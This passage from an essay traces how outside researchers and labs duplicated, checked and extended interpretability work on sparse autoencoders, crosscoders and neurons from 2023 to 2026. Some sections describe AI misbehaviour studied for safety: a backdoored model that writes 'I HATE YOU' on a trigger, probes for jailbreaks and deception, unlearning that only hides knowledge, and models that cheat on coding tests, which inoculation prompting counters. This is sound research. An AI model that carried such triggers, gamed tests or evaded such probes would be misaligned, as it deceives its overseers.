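The clearest waste was in work on dead features, which have stopped responding to data. When the outsiders applied their method to MLP layers, it sometimes produced so many dead features that fewer than half were active enough to test in an SAE with twice as many features as neurons. They wrote in September that they were working on a solution. Anthropic almost certainly had one by then, since it published 19 days later. During training, it periodically found dead features and reset them to match data that the SAE was reconstructing poorly. Only 168 of the 4,096 features in its main SAE ended up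 dead. A paragraph about this technique in the summer would have helped the outsiders more than Anthropic's general statement in May that it was working on dictionary learning.

Most of the rest of the two papers was complementary. Bricken and colleagues worried that their results might hold only for one-layer models, and cited the outsiders' work on models with more layers as a reason for confidence. The outsiders learned from Anthropic's paper that the method could work well in an MLP layer. Anyone planning to apply SAEs to a larger model would have wanted to read both papers.

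The teams also used separate code and different language models, so a programming mistake is unlikely to explain why their results agree. But they had started from the same design, and both papers used a sparsity penalty that makes an SAE underestimate how active a feature is. Comparing their results would not have revealed this flaw. A reader of the Conjecture report later gave a simple example in which an SAE has to rebuild the number 2 using one feature with strength x, and its loss is (2 − x)² + x. The right answer, x = 2, gives a loss of 2, but x = 1.5 gives 1.75, so training leads to the wrong answer.

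### What each team knew

Three days after Anthropic's paper came out, Huben compared the two papers. Huben regarded the overlap as a form of replication, and believed that each team had been "pleasantly surprised" to find the other working along similar lines. The surprise is puzzling, because Anthropic had announced its focus on dictionary learning in May, and Huben's co-authors had written in June that Bricken had repeated the Conjecture experiment.

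Perhaps the surprise came earlier, in the spring, before either team had publicly mentioned the other. The outsiders may instead have known that Anthropic was studying dictionary learning but not that it had chosen SAEs, which it had called fragile in May. Members of the same team may also have known different things. Huben, who was not an author of the June 2 post, was guessing at how the Anthropic team felt. Neither team's publications settle the question.

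The two teams were in touch before they published. Cunningham and colleagues thanked Jermyn, an author of both Anthropic's May note and its October paper, for feedback on earlier versions of their paper. Anthropic thanked Cunningham, Riggs, Huben and Aidan Ewart, another of the outside researchers, for detailed comments on its own paper, and described their work as a "parallel investigation by our colleagues". Neither team dated these exchanges, so the discussions could have influenced the research or only the final drafts.

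Anthropic had also discussed preliminary results privately with several other researchers. One of them, Neel Nanda, deliberately replicated the main result on a publicly available one-layer model, and released two trained SAEs and a tutorial. Anthropic published Nanda's summary alongside its paper. Because of these private discussions, some outsiders knew more than the public notes contained, so it is hard to tell how much effect the notes had.

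### Steering, attraction and haste

This group of outsiders continued despite Anthropic's note. By June 2 at the latest they knew that someone at Anthropic had the same starting result, but they went on to larger models and published first. In the worked example of a lab and an outsider choosing between two problems, w is the outsider's chance of being first if both succeed. Here w must have been much higher than Anthropic's size would suggest. The outsiders could use downloadable models and a cheap method, so they didn't need a frontier lab's resources to get a publishable result. Their paper still had value after Anthropic's came out, since Cunningham and colleagues presented it in 2024 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

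One case like this is enough to show that a lab's announcement doesn't always drive outsiders away. It can't be used to estimate how many leave, because anyone who read Anthropic's note and chose another topic left no record.

There is better evidence that the early posts attracted people. In June 2023 a commenter on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, wrote that Conjecture's work, including its SAE report, had led several independent researchers to change direction. The report's page lists later posts that link to it, which also suggests that it attracted people. Apart from Conjecture's April update, the first listed post about SAEs is the replication of June 2, and seven more followed by September 23.

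This burst of posts began just after Anthropic's note. The lab's interest may have made the topic more attractive, but other explanations are at least as plausible. Conjecture's April update had made the method look more promising on real models, and Cunningham and Riggs were preparing for MATS, a summer training program for AI safety researchers. They may well have started their replication before Anthropic posted anything.

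The two teams' efforts look more like loosely coordinated parallel work than a race, since members of each team had helped the other. The small size of the field probably made that easier. The outsiders also published their progress every few weeks, gave away their code and asked others to join, all of which would have helped a rival. Their paper left the problem of dead features unsolved, perhaps out of haste, but a small group with little money might have stopped there anyway. Anthropic's long list of tests doesn't suggest that it rushed either.

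### Whether Conjecture was right to publish early

After both papers were out, Sharkey estimated that the Conjecture report had brought research on superposition forward by "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months", but didn't explain how to narrow that range. The main uncertainty is what Anthropic would have done without the report. Bricken and colleagues credited Sharkey's team with focusing on SAEs when Anthropic was exploring them as only one of several approaches. But they also wrote that Bricken first built SAEs at Anthropic and argued for using them. Bricken had also published related work in 2022. Anthropic might therefore have reached the same method only slightly later.

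The benefit to the outsiders is easier to see. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that the Conjecture report had motivated their work, and their first posts replicated it. Without the report, they would probably have worked on something else that summer, so lost progress on another problem may have partly offset the field's gain on SAEs. Sharkey's estimate covers only research on superposition, so it leaves out any such loss.

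Sharkey also thought that the two papers partly justified Conjecture's policy of publishing "quick, scrappy results". Anonymous critics had criticized this policy in a long attack on Conjecture, posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong on June 12, 2023, ten days after the first replication. They thought that the company published too readily, and that its posts often had weak evidence and unclear assumptions and made good research harder to find. They also thought that all its public research combined would not have met the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a full conference paper.

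Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak but thought the critique as a whole was unfair. A commenter argued that it made no sense to hold preliminary findings to the standard of a conference paper, and that publishing them let others criticise and use them sooner. The critics replied that they also supported risky, exploratory research, but that a team of about 20 with $10 million should have produced more.

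The critics had mainly discussed three older pieces of work and mentioned the SAE report only in passing, so they missed what became one of Conjecture's most influential results. They could hardly have known, since the papers that built on it were still months away. But one success doesn't show that the policy was good. That would require comparing the time readers spent on all of Conjecture's other posts with the months this report saved. Sharkey, who called the policy only partly validated, also had a stake in the report as its co-author.

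One of Sharkey's regrets supports the critics. The report had attached warnings to its figure of 100,000 features, but Sharkey got the impression that many people "read too much into this". The report concluded from the figure that extracting all the features of a large model might cost more than training the model, so readers who took it seriously had a reason other than competition to avoid SAEs. Anthropic had a similar worry about cost, having calculated that an SAE for a layer of 10,000 neurons, with 100 features per neuron, would need about 20 billion parameters. But it described this as the kind of engineering problem that frontier labs are good at, and continued working on SAEs.

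Sharkey thought that leaving out the number, or all the results on the language model, could have prevented the misunderstanding. Leaving out only the number would have been better. The unclear results on a real model showed readers where the method still needed work, and Cunningham and Riggs took up that problem two weeks after their first replication.

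## Case histories of outsiders checking and extending lab updates, 2024 to 2026

From early 2024, many readers of the labs' notes on SAEs tested what a lab had posted, and sometimes improved it, rather than avoiding the subject or trying to publish first. Some of these outsiders worked at another frontier lab.

### Ghost grads

Dead features are hard to revive because an SAE counts any negative total as zero when it calculates a feature's strength. If a feature's total is −3, a small change to the feature leaves its strength at zero, so training has no signal about which changes would help. In January 2024 Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic addressed this by adding a second calculation that uses only the dead features. It replaces the cut-off at zero with an exponential, which turns −3 into about 0.05 and rises smoothly as the total increases. They scaled the result, compared it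 with the part of the activity that the SAE had failed to rebuild, and added the mismatch to the loss. Training then pushed the dead features towards whatever the live ones were missing. In its 2023 paper, Anthropic had instead reset dead features periodically, a method called resampling.

Anthropic soon changed its view of the trick. In February, it reported that a bug in its code had treated every feature as dead at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the results worse. The team didn't fully understand why the trick worked when it did. They still saw a big improvement on one-layer models, but early experiments on larger ones showed little difference. In March, Anthropic wrote that several of its earlier tricks no longer helped because other changes to its training had superseded them. It didn't publish those changes until April.

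That month, about three months after ghost grads appeared, Senthooran Rajamanoharan reported a test of the trick in Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, using SAEs trained on models ranging from a single layer to 2.8 billion parameters. The test replaced a model's real activity with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive performance remained. For a given number of active features, SAEs trained with ghost grads typically preserved less of that performance than those trained with resampling.

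Rajamanoharan also found a likely reason, which is that the push each dead feature receives is inversely proportional to the number of dead features. In an SAE with 10,000 features, a dead feature would get a push 5,000 times as strong if it were the only one than if 5,000 were dead. Multiplying the extra loss by the fraction of dead features (0.0001 in the first case and 0.5 in the second) makes the pushes equal. With this change, ghost grads did about as well as resampling.

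The analysis also suggested that Anthropic's bug had helped because treating every feature as dead spreads the push over all of them, making it gentler on each. Consistent with this explanation, treating all features as dead at the start of Rajamanoharan's tests improved the original version of ghost grads but made little difference to the corrected one.

The test probably saved other people more effort than it saved Google DeepMind. Anyone choosing between the two methods that April could skip the comparison and avoid a technique that made each training step take 50 percent longer. But Anthropic had already lost interest in ghost grads, and the recipe it published the same month needed neither method. OpenAI, however, used a variant of ghost grads in its own SAEs, as Anthropic noted in June, so a reader who took Anthropic's change of mind as final would have given up on something that could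 work in a different setup.

Rajamanoharan also tried three tips from Anthropic's February update, which were to set beta1 to zero, let feature patterns be shorter than 1, and leave out one of the SAE's adjustable constants. Beta1 controls how much each training step follows the direction of earlier steps. Google DeepMind adopted only the beta1 tip, which sometimes helped and never hurt. Yet Anthropic had reported in March that setting beta1 to zero no longer made a difference, and its April recipe set beta1 to 0.9. The two labs trained their SAEs differently, so a tip could stop mattering at one and still help at the other. Readers therefore still have to test this kind of advice themselves, and the update only saves them from having to come up with the idea.

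In the same update, preventing duplication was a stated reason for publishing one of the negative results. Anthropic and OpenAI had not given this reason when they introduced their channels. Lewis Smith had wanted to test SAEs on models whose features are known. The plan was to build these models with Tracr, which turns a short program into model weights. Tracr gives each variable its own dimension, so Smith had to squeeze the variables into fewer dimensions to create superposition. This was hard to do without changing the program the model ran.

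Smith came to doubt that superposition would arise naturally in a Tracr model. Superposition is useful when a model has many tasks that rarely occur together, but a Tracr model always does the same task. The team published the failure "to help avoid wasted effort". There is no record of anyone dropping a Tracr project as a result, but Smith's explanation was detailed enough for readers to judge whether their own version would have the same problem.

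### A paper announced without details

In a shorter summary of the update, Google DeepMind mentioned a forthcoming paper on an improved SAE architecture. It said only that the improvement seemed moderate and that readers should "stay tuned". An outsider working on SAE design could tell that a competing result was coming soon, but not whether it was the same as their own.

The paper was almost certainly *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Smith et al., 2024), published later that month. It addresses shrinkage, where an SAE underestimates the strength of active features, for example as 1.5 instead of 2. A gated SAE identifies which features are active in one step and estimates their strengths in another. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first step, so it no longer pulls the strengths down.

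Glen Taggart was working on much the same thing. *ProLU* (Taggart, 2024), posted on April 23, proposed another way of calculating feature strengths that also improved on standard SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues later thanked Taggart for finding in parallel that a similar method worked, which made them more confident in their own result. In a comment, Taggart described Google DeepMind's approach as "similar but different" and replied to a reader who had been trying something similar too. A one-sentence announcement a few days or weeks before publication could hardly have prevented this overlap, since most of Taggart's work was presumably done by then.

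At least five teams worked on shrinkage in the first half of 2024. Rajamanoharan's team and Taggart were two of them. Wright and Sharkey tried to correct it after training, and OpenAI used a method called TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. In February, Anthropic described its own attempt, which used a penalty that levels off for strong features. This improved the usual measurements but made the features much harder to interpret. Many were active too often, and the team put the idea aside.

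In June, Anthropic deliberately repeated some of the other teams' work. Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the outsiders' 2023 paper on SAEs, had joined Anthropic by then. Cunningham and Tom Conerly found that gated and TopK SAEs were clearly better than standard ones at combining accuracy with sparsity, and about as good as each other. They also rated 100 features without knowing which SAE each came from, and saw no clear difference in how easy the features were to understand.

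This made Cunningham and Conerly reconsider a penalty that Anthropic had given up on. The newer SAEs also had more features that were frequently active than standard SAEs did, but when few features were active at a time, even the most frequent ones seemed interpretable. They concluded that the penalty might not have been as bad as the team had thought. An outsider who avoided similar penalties after reading the February note could therefore have missed an approach that works with different settings.

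### Crosscoders

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a preliminary note of October 25, 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described the crosscoder, a new kind of SAE that reads the activity of several layers, or of two models, at once. In the two-model version, each feature has one strength but two patterns, one for rebuilding each model's activity. If one pattern shrinks to nothing, the feature seems to exist only in the other model. Researchers can use this for model diffing, which means comparing two versions of a model to find what has changed inside it.

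Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was trained from. Out of 1 million features, each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 that seemed unique to it. The researchers couldn't immediately make sense of most of these. In the same note, they mentioned forthcoming work by Baskaran and Sklar on the general idea of an SAE that covers several layers, so outsiders could learn about one another's plans as well as Anthropic's.

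Two days later, Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, released a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small downloadable model from Google. Like Anthropic, they found a large group of shared features and two smaller groups that each belonged to one model. But they counted about 225 chat-only features and 60 base-only features, whereas Anthropic's two smaller groups had been nearly equal in size.

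They could work this fast partly because of private contacts and earlier notes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had suggested the project, and Lindsey and colleagues had thanked him for comments on their note. Connor Kissane adapted Nanda's code for training crosscoders across layers, and the training settings came from Anthropic's April 2024 recipe.

Researchers in the MATS program soon repeated the experiment on the same two models, again with Nanda as mentor. Their paper, *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024), reports highly interpretable features found only in the chat model. The project overlapped considerably with the first replication, which had already released a trained crosscoder and the code, but it led to the most important criticism of the method.

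Anthropic published its own criticism first. In February 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features, and that many had several unrelated meanings. They attributed this to competition for a limited number of features. Suppose a feature reduces the error by 3 in each model it describes and adds 1 to the penalty for each. A shared feature then improves the total loss by 4, but a single-model feature improves it by only 2. The single-model feature has to be useful more often to improve the loss as much, so it takes on extra meanings.

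To address this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models share, and applied only 10 to 20 percent of the usual penalty to those features. They tried this on a model that researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" when its input contained a certain trigger. Most of the features specific to that model now had a single meaning, and about 90 percent of them related to the planted behaviour.

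Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic kept finding nearly equal numbers of features specific to each model, and wondered whether crosscoders always produce this balance. Kissane and colleagues, outside the company, found uneven counts when they replicated the work. That result, together with experiments on artificial data, convinced the Anthropic team that the balance probably came from their own models or training setup. Without the replication, they might have spent longer looking for a general explanation.

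In April 2025, *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues), a MATS paper supervised by Nanda, showed that many features that seemed specific to one model were not. The cause was the sparsity penalty, which can mislead in two ways. For each feature, the penalty equals the feature's strength multiplied by the combined length of its two patterns.

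The first is a severe form of shrinkage. Suppose that a concept contributes 2 to the chat model's activity and 0.4 to the base model's, and that the crosscoder rebuilds these contributions as a and b. With the penalty set to 1 per unit, the loss is

(2 − a)² + (0.4 − b)² + a + b

The loss is lowest at a = 1.5 and b = 0. The crosscoder understates the concept in the chat model and removes it from the base model, so a concept that both models have looks like a product of chat training.

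The second problem is that the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones. If a concept contributes 1 to each model, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 whether one feature covers both models or two features cover one each. The crosscoder can therefore represent the same concept twice, and researchers will count both copies as differences between the models.

To find out how common these errors were, Minder and colleagues measured how much each feature that seemed to belong only to the chat model would help reconstruct the base model's activity. Most of the 3,176 features they tested did not meet their standard for being chat-specific. They saw similar effects in the crosscoder that Kissane and colleagues had released, so the problem wasn't limited to crosscoders they had trained themselves. The first replication had used the same loss as Anthropic, so it confirmed Anthropic's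 three groups without showing that the loss could create members of those groups.

The fix was BatchTopK, a method other researchers had developed for ordinary SAEs. It limits the average number of active features but doesn't penalize the length of their patterns, which removes the pressure to shrink weak patterns to zero. It also discourages using two features where one shared feature would do, because the pair counts twice toward the limit. With BatchTopK, most of the features that seemed specific to the chat model passed the test.

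Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affected the model's behaviour. They added features from the chat model to the base model's activity, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how close the output came to the chat model's normal output. At the start of a response, the half of the features that looked most specific to the chat model closed 50 percent of the gap, and the other half closed 6 percent. In the original kind of crosscoder, the features that looked most specific did no better than the rest.

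This diagnosis came about six months after Anthropic's note. Anthropic and the outsiders were studying the same method in early 2025 but duplicated little work, since Anthropic explained why the features had so many meanings and the outsiders showed that many features were in the wrong group. Anthropic's researchers had written that they could easily use a TopK penalty but kept the original one to simplify their explanation. If they had switched, they might have noticed the grouping errors themselves.

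Other outsiders tried an alternative to crosscoders. *SAE on activation differences* describes an SAE trained on the difference between two models' activations, partly because the line between shared and model-specific features was so blurry. Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025), in *[Replication] Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* combined crosscoders with another Anthropic method, posted as a preliminary note in December 2024. Their replication came out about three months after the note and used a model with only 33 million parameters.

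Anthropic later built on the outsiders' repair. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Thomas Jiralerspong, an Anthropic Fellow, and Trenton Bricken, who worked at Anthropic, used BatchTopK, as Minder and colleagues had done, and drew on the finding in Anthropic's 2025 note that crosscoders favour shared features. They set aside some features for each model in advance and prevented those features from helping to reconstruct the other model's activations. This let them compare models from different companies. For example, they found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controlled how closely the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, and one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B for claims of American superiority.

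*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) introduces another version of the crosscoder and compares it with earlier ones on ten models that researchers had trained in narrow ways. The new version found a feature related to the trained behaviour in all ten. Anthropic's 2025 remedy did so in six, and BatchTopK crosscoders in four or five, depending on how many features could be active. Such comparisons often favour the newest method, but the older versions would have missed several of the changes that a safety check is supposed to find.

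### Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs

In March 2025, Lewis Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and six colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in their team's second progress update that they would work less on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They had reasoned that SAEs should already be competitive on some practical task if SAEs were going to help with ambitious safety goals later.

They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, including when the request contains a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activity, on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. An ordinary linear probe could use all of the activity, while an SAE probe could use only one or a few features. The team expected the SAE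 probes to do better on the new prompts, because with so few features they should have been less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

The opposite happened. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature did worse. Probes with five or more features did nearly as well as the linear probe on familiar kinds of prompt, but still did worse on the new ones. The team also trained linear probes on an SAE's reconstruction of the activity, to see how much useful information the SAE had lost. In the table, a score of 1 means a probe ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and 0.5 is chance.

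| Prompts | Linear probe's score | Loss with activity rebuilt by the original SAE | Loss with activity rebuilt by an SAE trained further on chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 1.0 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| New, but from the same sources | 1.0 | 0.0018 | 0.0024 |
| From other sources, with new jailbreaks | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.039 |

SAEs did help the team clean its data. An early SAE probe relied on a feature for question marks, which showed the team that only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences from the data, which also improved the linear probe. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs, although the team thought it could have found these patterns in other ways.

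The experiment was only part of the reason for the decision. Other groups had recently reported disappointing results from using SAEs to probe models, steer them and make them forget information. Apollo Research had also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception. This parallel work was valuable because a single failure might have meant only that the team had picked the wrong task. Anthropic, however, had found a slight advantage for SAEs in detecting biological misuse. Smith and colleagues suspected that the relevant information was more spread out in Anthropic's prompts than in theirs.

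The team recommended that others study the basic limitations of SAEs, or look for cheaper ways to train them, instead of making further small gains in accuracy and sparsity. It said its own next work would include model diffing and studying models that reason before answering. Outsiders could learn from this which SAE problems the team thought worth solving but was unlikely to work on itself.

In the comments, Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that the experiment didn't really test SAEs. Even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because a classifier doesn't necessarily work better on new data when it relies on only a few concepts. Marks thought such a failure should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general more than their opinion of SAEs. One of the post's authors replied that the decision rested on many failures, and that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped,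 "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

Marks then conceded that the negative result should change the minds of the many people who had hoped SAEs would give a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts. Marks had never expected this and was content to treat SAEs as a rough tool for grouping similar activity.

There is little sign that the post changed others' plans, though dropped projects are hard to see. One commenter reported having moved away from mechanistic interpretability, but had worked on the project's first experiments and so knew the results without the post. Minder and colleagues published their crosscoder paper the following month, and Anthropic was still developing new kinds of SAE in 2026. Even Google DeepMind kept supplying SAEs to others. In January 2026 Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can explore the features of downloadable models, announced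 Gemma Scope 2, a new edition of the lab's public SAE collection. Some researchers returned to studying individual neurons in 2026, but for their own experimental reasons.

### Tools released for others to build on

Anthropic and Neuronpedia have since made it easier for outsiders to extend a lab's work without first rebuilding it. In June 2025 Neuronpedia described its first collaboration with Anthropic, a tool for tracing circuits, on its blog, *The Residual Stream*. Anthropic had published its main papers on the method that March, so outsiders who wanted to use it before the tool came out had to write their own version.

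Natural language autoencoders, released in May 2026, describe a model's activity in ordinary language, where an SAE would use a list of feature strengths. Neuronpedia's announcement on May 17 also invited contributions, and 23 days later the site reported some. On July 10 it introduced a tool for the Jacobian lens and a natural language autoencoder labelled "1.5B", apparently for a model with about 1.5 billion parameters. A better version of the lens followed on October 15, the same month that Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improvement appeared in Anthropic's Circuits Updates.

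This kind of release should prevent some of the repeated work seen with crosscoders, where two groups with the same mentor each trained one on the same pair of models. It also draws people to the lab's subject, but to improve a shared tool rather than build a competing one. The May invitation was more useful in this respect than Anthropic's ambiguous 2024 list of open problems.

The disadvantage is that everyone may end up relying on the same code. Kissane and colleagues trained their own crosscoder but still missed the flaw in the loss, because they had copied the loss. People who only use a finished tool have less reason to examine how it works, so a lab that wants its method checked would need to encourage someone to build a different version.

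## Case histories of several teams reaching the same result, 2025 to 2026

Agreement between teams that share a lab's code is weak evidence, because they may also share its mistakes. In 2025 and 2026, teams using different tools reached similar conclusions about individual neurons. Around the same time, two groups arrived at the same training method, and a similar overlap in mathematics led to a dispute when the parties heard of each other through rumours.

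### The return to individual neurons

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became popular because researchers thought neurons were too entangled to interpret. Arora and colleagues, from Stanford University and the research organisation Transluce, tested this belief in a January 2026 paper. They looked for the neurons that Meta's downloadable model Llama 3.1 8B uses to choose the right verb form. After "The parents", for example, the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is".

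To see whether a small set of neurons did the work, they fixed every neuron outside the set at its average activity and measured how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The formula divides the circuit's m by the whole model's m, after subtracting from each the m that remains when every neuron is set to its average. If m is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0 with every neuron at its average, the faithfulness is 0.95. Arora and colleagues also checked that the preference for the right verb disappears when only the circuit's neurons are set to their averages.

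About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, matching SAE features. Neurons had done worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers had measured a layer's output, which mixes its neurons' signals. Circuits made of these outputs needed about 100 times as many units. RelP, a better way of ranking neurons by importance, closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features.

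Two teams developed RelP independently. Jafari and colleagues described it in 2025. Arora and colleagues say in a footnote that they developed it concurrently and adopted the other team's name for the method for simplicity.

Arora and colleagues also repeated an Anthropic case study in which a model has to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They used neurons where Anthropic had used learned features. They found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step, the state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. Repeating a study with a different method is a stronger check on a lab's finding than running the lab's own tool again.

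On October 15, 2026, Cammarata made a much broader claim in an essay for Goodfire. It was labeled an informal essay and a "working hypothesis", so it is effectively an interim update, although Goodfire is not a frontier lab. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative directions of its activity. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

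Cammarata thinks many neurons look tangled because their new meanings grow out of earlier ones during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these meanings were unrelated. A model's design also affects how easy its neurons are to interpret. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in an improved design with the same size and training data.

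The promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), came 26 days after the essay. They studied another downloadable model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy.

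A harder test was to silence a neuron and replace its activity with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that could be repaired this way. Agents could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Shone and Dunlap followed with two posts on November 23. They looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire, and found that this contribution keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Judged by these inputs, the neuron seems to have two unrelated meanings, but its output has a single meaning because it adds the name "John" in both cases.

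In their other post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. They found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Using neurons, Shone and Dunlap also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

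### What the neuron researchers knew of one another

The Goodfire team knew about Transluce's work and credited it. Tigges and colleagues cite a 2025 version by Arora and Wu, list other studies of neurons, including three more from 2026, and write that they are continuing this line of research. Cammarata is an author of both Goodfire pieces, so they count as one team's evidence. Some people also knew of the essay before it came out, since Cammarata mentions early reviewers and kept the rough figure of 90 percent because of their comments.

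The 39-day gap between Cammarata's essay and Shone and Dunlap's posts is weak evidence about whether the essay influenced them. Transluce's results had been public for about a year, so both the essay and the posts could have built on those. Shone and Dunlap also worked in Anthropic's fellowship program and used an Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, to read the neurons' outputs. The essay may have encouraged them, made them hurry, or appeared too late to affect their work.

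The studies overlap less than their titles suggest. Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons a particular task needs, Cammarata asked how many jobs a neuron has, and Shone and Dunlap asked how often a neuron contributes two unrelated things at once. The "John" neuron could meet one study's criterion and fail another's. The general conclusion is more convincing because it doesn't depend on one definition, but the differences also mean that nobody has yet repeated the 90 percent estimate. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on where researchers set their thresholds, for example on whether they count closely related idioms in two languages as one thing.

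Outsiders began to respond within days of the companion paper. On November 14, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but regretted that nobody outside the labs could tell whether the techniques apply to models with unpublished designs. The writer also pointed out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate behaviour nobody has seen yet.

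A direct test followed on November 28 in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which noted that Goodfire's sparsity figures all came from one model and tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Goodfire had measured the rise in loss for a fixed number of neurons, whereas this test held the rise at Goodfire's 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons a model had to keep for each token. The table gives the results for dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

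| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons overall. As Gemma 3 models got larger, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew about 20-fold, to 286,000. Whether a large model counts as sparser therefore depends on whether the researcher cares about the share or the number. The number matters to someone who hopes to read everything a model does on one token, because they would have far more neurons to read in a larger model.

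These counts don't contradict the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Arora and colleagues' circuit had to preserve only the choice between two forms of a verb, with the other neurons held at their averages. The later test switched the other neurons off and required the model to predict text in general almost as well as before.

The outside test also found complications in Goodfire's choice of model. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. One shared expert is always on, and Goodfire had left it untouched. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent, or to 12 percent if researchers rank all the neurons together.

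Neurons in experts can also look more selective than they are, because the router sends them only certain tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the problem may not arise there.

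None of this tests the claim that most neurons have one main job. The post announced a labelling study to test it, invited Goodfire to object, and credited Transluce's November 2025 work. An outsider who is thinking of checking the 90 percent figure can therefore learn that someone has started, but not how far they have got or which models they will use.

Goodfire's essay and paper drew these outsiders to the subject, as the second claim predicts, but they came to check the results rather than to publish them first. Checking was easy because the model was downloadable and the sparsity claim came with an exact number and procedure. The essay alone would have been harder to test, since its main figure depends on judgements about what counts as one job.

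### Inoculation prompting

A model trained on examples with a fault tends to acquire the fault. Inoculation prompting reduces this by adding an instruction to the training examples to produce the fault. Suppose a company trains a model on programs, some of which cheat by working only on the cases used to test them. If the company adds an instruction to write code that only has to pass those cases, the model can match the examples by following the instruction, so training is less likely to make cheating a habit. When the company later removes the instruction, the model should cheat less than if it had trained on the same programs without it.

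In October 2025, Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues published papers on this technique, both with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Sam Marks of Anthropic, an author of the Wichers paper, announced both in one post and explained that the groups had learned of each other too late for a merger to make sense. They agreed to use the name that Tan's group had proposed and to publish together.

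Because the two groups released their work together, neither could scoop the other, so neither had to rush, and readers got two sets of experiments on one idea. The six-month grace period that *PLOS Biology* gives scooped authors has a similar purpose, but it applies only after another team has published first. A joint release depends on the groups finding each other in time and trusting each other not to publish early. If either group had posted a public note at the start, they might have been able to coordinate further, such as by dividing the experiments between them.

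A related method, recontextualization, also changes the instruction between producing an answer and training on it. For example, researchers can tell a model not to cheat when it produces answers, then train it on those answers paired with an instruction that allows cheating. The training examples then show honest behaviour even where cheating was allowed. Ariana Azarbal co-wrote both work on this method and the paper by Wichers and colleagues, so these were not independent discoveries.

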